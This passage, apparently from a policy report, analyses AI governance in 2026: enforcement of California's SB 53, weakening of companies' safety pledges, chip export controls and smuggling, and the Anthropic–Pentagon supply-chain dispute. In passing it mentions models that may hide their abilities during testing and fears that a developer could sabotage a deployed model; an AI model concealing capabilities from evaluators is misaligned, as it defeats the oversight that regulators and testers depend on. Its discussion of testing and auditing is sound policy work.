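The first public dispute over California's SB 53 shows how difficult the law can be to enforce. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under OpenAI's own framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against a model that pursues the wrong goals. The group also accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI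 replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods.

The accusation comes from a campaign group and is not a finding by the attorney general. However, OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence, and a law that makes companies follow their own plans is only as clear as those plans. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve such plans on 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. They add that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

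State laws could also disappear before courts have clarified them. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of state laws on AI rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 in 2024, though most of these have nothing to do with frontier models. The Trump administration had backed the failed ten-year moratorium on such laws with a threat to withhold federal money. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order setting up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. The prospect of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage legislatures from passing laws, an effect that a count of passed laws will not show.

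### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the companies had kept them. The study broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

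The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. Scores also varied widely between the commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
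| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

Some of these numbers are misleading. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so most of them automatically passed the questions on marking. The other half still averaged 84 per cent. A low score on security may only mean that a company kept its defences secret, which can be sensible. The researchers also give two averages for weight security, 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. The whole difference comes from the software company Palantir, which scores zero in one place and full marks in the other.

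Many commitments were so vague that scoring them took a lot of judgement. One was to "protect children", and Meta received the point for working with child protection groups even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers before they discussed the rest. If they had given points at random at the average rate, they would have agreed about half the time.

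The study can show whether a company kept its promises, but not whether the promises changed what it did. All sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, for example, which they would surely have done anyway to attract customers. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the early signers were already working in much the way the commitments described. If so, they would probably have acted much the same without signing.

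Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Customers don't reward companies much for this, so the pledges are a more plausible cause here, but the two companies might have signed the agreements anyway.

### Promises that companies rewrite

Companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those limits. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight of the twenty signatories had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

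Publishing a framework doesn't commit a company for long, because the company can change the text. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive frameworks and traced 710 commitments through them. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. In 64 per cent of the important changes, the company's account of the revision did not clearly identify what had changed. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a general mention of that kind of commitment counts as identifying the change. Companies did not clearly announce 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

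These results call for some caution. A system from Anthropic's Claude family did most of the coding, and Anthropic is one of the companies studied. Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually, but no other person coded them independently. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened, which raises the total. The count also gives a small change in reporting the same weight as an abandoned promise to stop training.

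Some companies are more open about their revisions than others. Since version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing the changes in every revision, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In nine cases, companies put a changed text at the same web address or under the same version label, so two people could have downloaded different documents with the same name.

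The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute has campaigned for slower AI development, and it grades companies by averaging the opinions of seven experts, some of them prominent critics of the industry. But the retreat is easy to check because the old and new texts are both public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

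In the race game between two states, a player who holds back alone gets the worst result, and companies are in a similar position. A company can promise to stop without losing revenue while the danger is remote, but as the danger gets closer, keeping the promise means giving up revenue to competitors who may carry on. The promise is therefore most likely to fail just when it is supposed to matter. A pledge to stop only if competitors also stop may be more honest than one the company would never keep, but no company will stop if each waits for the others.

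SB 53 only partly solves this problem. A company that ignores its published framework breaks the law, but it can legally weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. Zhu notes that neither California nor the EU requires a company to list every change, and proposes that both should. Such a list would take little effort to produce and would show where a company had weakened its commitments, but it would not prevent the company from doing so. That would require legislators to write at least some of the commitments themselves.

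Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, was subject to both binding rules and a voluntary pledge. It signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless credited it with useful arrangements for handling incidents, and thought its grade largely reflected Chinese regulation. Reviewers for the institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) had praised several practices that the law required of Chinese companies, including labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. This suggests that the law achieved more than the pledge, although labelling content is much easier than planning for a catastrophe.

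### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control it sets out for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological or chemical weapons.
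2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which managers, a risk department, auditors and a board committee each check the work of others, but government supervisors can also inspect and punish banks. The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

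The first layer will probably change little, since most signatories already tested their models. The outside audits and board committees could make more difference. In July the Future of Life Institute had criticised Google DeepMind for lacking an independent audit and a clear body that could halt a release without the executives' approval. It also wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the company's safety advisory group. Anthropic had already committed to outside audits. These findings give a rough picture of how the companies worked before the accord. Nobody had recorded a similar picture before the 2023 pledges.

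A company could show that it is complying by naming its auditor and board committee members and publishing at least a summary of the auditor's findings. Reporting whether it delayed or changed a model as a result would be more informative than reporting the number of problems found, because a careful auditor will find more of them. Without such details, a press release announcing the four layers would show only that the company has defined a formal structure.

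People who favour self-regulation can argue that companies know their own systems better than legislators do and can update a voluntary standard within weeks. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, views favourably a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies, but notes that it leaves questions open. Speed is an advantage when models change every few months, but companies can weaken a voluntary standard just as quickly, as the revised pause pledges show.

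### How well outsiders can check

The laws and pledges differ in who sees the evidence and who can punish a breach.

| Measure | Who sees the evidence | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Regulators; researchers can observe apps and websites | National data protection authorities |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The Commission; the public sees much less | The Commission |
| SB 53 | The public sees frameworks and model reports; the state receives incident reports | California's attorney general |
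| 2023 White House pledges | The public, if companies publish it | Nobody directly |
| September 2026 accord | The board committee; the public, if companies publish it | Nobody directly |

A broken pledge can have legal consequences in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission would first have to show that the company broke its promise, which is difficult if the promise is vague and the company holds the evidence.

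Researchers could study the GDPR because its effects were visible from outside, for example in the number of suppliers on a website or the permissions that an app requests. Outsiders cannot count the safety tests that a frontier developer skipped. Stricter laws may therefore produce fewer published findings than the GDPR did, but that would not prove that they work less well.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of large models became less transparent in 2025 after improving the year before. Outside evaluators usually test models under voluntary agreements, as *Position* notes, so a developer can decide how much they see. This gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for more rigorous third-party assessment. An auditor's independence will depend partly on who chooses and pays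 it, and on whether it can publish its findings without the developer's consent.

Of the measures in the table, the EU rules go furthest towards solving this problem for AI, because the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint experts to examine it. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The Commission still needs people who know which tests to run and can tell whether a model behaves differently during testing.

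## Export controls and dependence on foreign AI

A government can count chips, though it may find it hard to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. Chesterman observes that private companies decide what frontier AI to build and when to release it, while states keep strong powers over the inputs those companies need. Since October 2022 the United States has used one of these powers against China by requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips. The licences are a good test of whether a state can control a technology through a scarce input.

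### The hold on the supply chain

Nvidia and AMD, two Californian companies, design many of the world's most powerful AI chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the most advanced equipment for printing circuits. The chips also need very fast memory, which comes mostly from two South Korean companies and one American one. To stop relying on these suppliers, a Chinese company would have to replace nearly all of them.

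Much of this chain lies outside the United States, but a foreign factory that uses American tools or software may need an American licence to sell what it makes. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, extended this licence requirement to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The Netherlands and Japan have also tightened their own rules, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute.

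### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia lowered only the second speed and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then closed this loophole by focusing on calculating speed.

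The bureau measures that speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 manages 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its size. It also had plenty of fast memory, which made it good at running AI models for users. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025.

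The Biden administration had tried to extend export controls to the rest of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule, which also contained the January 2025 controls on model weights. The rule would have given eighteen close allies easy access to chips, almost completely excluded countries under an American arms embargo, and capped imports of computing power everywhere else. The Trump administration shelved it in May 2025, days before it was due to take effect. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the government did not replace the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips in countries such as Singapore.

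Policy on sales to China changed direction even faster. The administration allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, and in December it approved the H200, whose performance score is nearly seven times as high. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such exports with case-by-case review. It capped sales to China at half of sales to American customers and required buyers to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have decided that controlled sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

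The Chinese government then restricted purchases of the chips, telling companies in January 2026 to buy H200s only in special circumstances (BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)*, 2026). By May ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had not delivered any (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that sales of the H200 and related chips later reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, while about 600,000 H200s waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November.

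In the same week, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 750 H100s. The rule also covers chips already in place (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), and data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos. Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also develop advanced models, so inspectors may struggle to tell whether a rented chip is being used for recommendations or model development.

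The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, not the bureau, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that the fellow had never seen this happen before. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over foreign chip sales. Earlier in the year, Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested changes, through Nvidia, to the conditions for selling them H200s. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) adds that nobody outside the government knows whether the Commerce Department accepted any.

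### China's computing power

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies own or rent the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is about 14 per cent of the world total it uses for comparison.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
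| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese models seem to need, and its figure was nearly the same. The agreement is encouraging, but two estimates this rough could agree by chance. The unit also ignores memory and software, so an H20 counts as only 15 per cent of an H100, even though the H20 may be better at answering users' questions.

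Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap left by export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. David Feith, who supports the controls, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce 1 or 2 per cent as much as the United States. Huawei can increase its output every year and still fall further behind, because Nvidia's output is growing too.

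### Counting smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the most thorough estimate of chip smuggling. It puts the total to the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate averages the results of two methods. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing, and adjusts that number down for false or exaggerated claims and up for smuggling that nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. The median results were 530,000 and 700,000.

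The share of smuggling that comes to light makes an enormous difference to the first method. If the allegations were all true,

total smuggled = known smuggling ÷ share detected

A detection rate of 80 per cent would make the total 375,000, and 10 per cent would make it 3 million. Epoch AI considers both rates possible. Two cases account for about nine tenths of the known chips. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of that to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

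Customs records offer another way to check for chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in exports to China. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so importers have less reason to lie than exporters. C4ADS (2026), a research group that maps smuggling networks, found other routes, including purchases by universities.

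Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the American government had only eight export-control officers working abroad in 2025, and only one of them in Southeast Asia. An officer who inspected a warehouse that December saw dummy servers with stickers peeled off the real ones. Congress has since funded more officers, and there should be 20 by the end of 2026.

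### Gaps in the rules and evasion

Most of the computing power that leaked through the export controls was probably obtained legally. According to ChinaTalk's figures, after October 2022 China legally bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents of chips designed to stay within the limits and rented about another million. That total is roughly three times the smuggled amount, though the two are about equal at the top of the smuggling range. The Institute for Progress puts rented and smuggled chips almost level in 2026, at 24 and 22 per cent of China's computing power.

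The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule explains only part of this. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Southeast Asian data centres had been renting chips to Chinese customers since 2022. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that cloud companies check their customers, but it did not put the proposal into force. Stricter rules would also have pushed some of the legal trade into smuggling. Southeast Asian operators who supply only Chinese customers may now find it more profitable to sell their chips on the black market than to look for other clients.

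Enforcing the new rule may cost Nvidia little. Its interim chief executive said that other customers would buy the chips, although the investment bank Jefferies forecast that enforcement could cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in a year (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If the chief executive is right, the structural power of business should be weak here, because the government can block a market without reducing the company's sales.

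### What the lag can show

American models lead Chinese ones by about six months, according to researchers in both countries whom Mint cites. The best open-weight models are also Chinese, so open-weight models now lag by nearly the same amount. The gap is much larger for some tasks than for others. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes compared the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with that of leading closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on access to frontier AI, gives the results.

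| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from them.

Dahl's subtraction doesn't show how much of a six-month lag the controls caused, because that would also require knowing how long the lag would have been without them. Chinese developers have less capital than American ones, so they might have lagged anyway. But they train their models on the outputs of American models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. This method, called distillation, can keep the lag short even when chips are scarce. Some leading Chinese models may also owe their quality to chips that the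 controls were supposed to keep out. Singh reports a claim by a former OpenAI researcher that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips.

A better test would compare developers that a rule affects with similar ones that it does not. The February 2027 deadline for rented chips offers a chance to do this. Suppose that developers who rent abroad are six months behind the American leaders before the deadline and nine months behind a year later. Meanwhile, developers who rely on chips inside China go from eight months behind to nine. The estimated effect of the rule is then

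(9 − 6) − (9 − 8) = 2 months

The other developers' extra month represents the effect of everything else that changed, such as faster American progress. The comparison would still be rough, because few companies train such models and some might replace rented chips with smuggled ones.

### Time gained or substitution

Supporters of the controls say they have given the United States more time. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which is good evidence that the controls have at least made chips scarce in China. BGR reports that Chinese companies had ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026. In H100-equivalents, that is more than two thirds of all the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. But buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need, and by 2026 the Chinese government was also restricting supply, so the US controls don't account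 for all of the unmet demand.

Critics say the controls pushed China to replace American chips sooner. Kyle Chan wrote in testimony to a congressional committee that China is trying to make nearly all of its semiconductor supply chain domestic. But the Chinese government announced ambitious targets for domestic chips in 2015, long before these controls, so the effort itself is not evidence that they backfired. The effort has had limited results so far, at least partly because the restrictions on chipmaking equipment hold back Huawei's factories, even as the restrictions on chips bring the company customers.

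The H200 policy tested a related idea, that selling China good chips would keep it dependent on American ones. The Chinese government rejected most of the chips. That counts against the 2026 policy, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had never restricted chips. After four years of changing rules, Chinese officials had good reason to regard American supply as unreliable. They also asserted political control by keeping chips from Chinese companies that wanted them.

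On present evidence, the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by an unknown amount, and have not yet produced a Chinese replacement for Nvidia. They have also changed what Chinese developers work on, in a direction Washington did not choose. Chan cites limited computing power as one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models and practical uses, and BOFIT makes a similar point. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for Congress, warns that efficient open models in Chinese factories could generate valuable industrial data, giving China an advantage that chip controls would not prevent.

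### What other states can control

Malaysia has many of the data centres that the new rule affects, but it cannot decide alone who may rent them, because the American government decides whether a large Chinese customer may use the chips. The Malaysian government will, however, know more about the chips. Its trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

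In August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey in England asked what control is possible for states without frontier developers. An American order had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 worldwide that June, a recent example of dependence on foreign AI. They conclude that no state except the United States and China is on a credible path to training frontier models independently. Those two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000.

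The paper finds four kinds of control within reach.

| Kind of control | What the state does | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | Keeps domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and vital services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data and rules | Controls sensitive data and gives itself the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest |
| National models | Adapts open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
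| Testing and skills | Tests models independently and trains people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The costs are the paper's own rough estimates. All four forms give a state more say over how people use AI within its borders, but little say over which models companies build.

Open-weight models make the first kind of control much more secure, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on domestic computers. But running a large model takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. The paper puts the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, which implies about $2 million to $3 million for 64. A government with many users would need several sets. The state also has to trust a model whose origins it cannot fully check and whose safeguards anyone with the weights can remove.

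Future open models may not be available either. China could forbid its companies to publish their best weights, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open weights that month, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Because new models could be withheld or restricted, Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store weights at home and to practise switching to them before a foreign service disappears. The stored models would still gradually fall behind those that well-equipped attackers use.

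The United Kingdom has already funded much of what the paper recommends, including a respected testing institute and a programme to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 130 to 180. Google DeepMind began in London but belongs to an American company. More public money would not guarantee Britain continued access to American models, and the paper argues that for a country this well equipped, the remaining problem is mainly diplomatic.

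The paper proposes that dependent states negotiate for advance notice of restrictions, published criteria for imposing them, and exemptions for allies. Such promises may not satisfy those states. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Building a rival to the frontier AI companies would be much harder than building Galileo, because those companies release new models every few months.

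Some states without a frontier developer have bargaining power. The Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC, and the American controls would be far weaker if either company supplied China freely. But Taiwan depends on American military support, so it could hardly threaten to cut off American companies. Most countries have no such company, and the paper suggests that they pool computing power and negotiate in groups.

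## Governments against individual companies

Malaysia cannot decide alone who rents the chips in its data centres, but the United States and China can give orders to the companies that build the leading models. Both governments have acted against technology companies at home since 2020. The United States barred Anthropic from military work and later made it withdraw two models. China halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group and removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores. These orders all took effect within days, but it is less clear how much they changed what the companies build.

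### A quarrel over two restrictions

Anthropic had worked with the American military for well over a year before they fell out. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies began using its Claude models in 2024, and the company received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

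That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance laws did not account for AI. For example, an agency might lawfully buy millions of records of people's movements, which an AI system could combine into a detailed account of each person's life.

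Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were understandable, but he would not let a supplier hold a veto over the department. The two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. Hegseth had a serious point, because a company could change its terms in the middle of a war. Amodei did too, because the meaning of "lawful" can change when Congress or the department's own lawyers change their minds.

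Hegseth gave the company three days. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out where necessary. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

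The formal decisions followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained about the company's hostility in the press. The next morning he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". This suggests that the ban was at least partly a way to win a contract dispute, although a negotiator may keep talking to a supplier he distrusts.

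### Why two laws gave two results

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts on 9 March. Both laws let the department exclude a supplier that poses a supply chain risk, but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
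| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary that might sabotage its own model. By then the government had largely backed away from the claim in Michael's memorandum. Neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Lin also found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under Section 3252, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

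The appeals court accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, but decided that Section 4713 doesn't require one. According to the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, and that the law covers what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why. A supplier that limits a product's use for protective reasons would therefore be exposed to Section 4713 but not to Section 3252, which covers sabotage.

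Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" took its meaning from the hostile words around it and that Katsas's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful terms in good faith. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. The objection is strong because a definition that covers most software suppliers would let officials choose which of them to exclude, with little guidance from the law.

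The courts also disagreed about why officials had acted, so the different definitions only partly explain their rulings. Lin cited the officials' angry public statements and Michael's friendly email. The majority in Washington pointed out that the department had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and had ended the relationship only when it refused a contract term. Both readings fit some of the facts. Lin was also judging broader measures, such as the ban on unrelated business, which are much harder to defend as ordinary purchasing decisions.

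The appeals court also deferred more to the military. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, weighing one company's financial losses against the prospect of judges managing how the military buys AI in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September it held that the department's failure to follow the required procedure before excluding the company had made no difference, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

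Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favor (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

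### What the exclusion achieved

Losing one case was enough to keep Anthropic out of Pentagon work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government "only had to win once". Once a contracting officer notifies them in writing, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though they can use it for other customers.

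But nine months of pressure did not get Hegseth the contract he wanted, which was for Claude without the two restrictions. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)), but it could evidently bear the loss. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the Nasdaq exchange, the most any company had raised in this way (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The next day Michael again called the company a risk and complained that it still barred Claude from weapons development and battlefield management (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). His description is broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

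The exclusion may have affected Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic itself. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, and Google later accepted "all lawful uses". If the ban frightened either company into terms it would otherwise have refused, the government influenced the industry without changing Anthropic's position. But Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the other suppliers had never raised its concerns. If that was true, they would probably have signed anyway, and Dahl's M for them is close to zero. The ban could still influence one of them the next time it considers refusing a government demand.

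The government also depended on the company it was punishing. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Lin cited the Mythos talks as a sign that officials did not really think the company would sabotage them. The talks also fit Lindblom's account of business power, although the government needed a product rather than investment.

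Hegseth chose the ban and never used the Defense Production Act, so the dispute shows only that the state can do without a supplier. An order under the Act would have been the most direct test of steering in the dispute, because the government would have been telling a frontier developer what to supply instead of refusing to buy from it. A court might have blocked the order, or Anthropic's engineers might have resigned.

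### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

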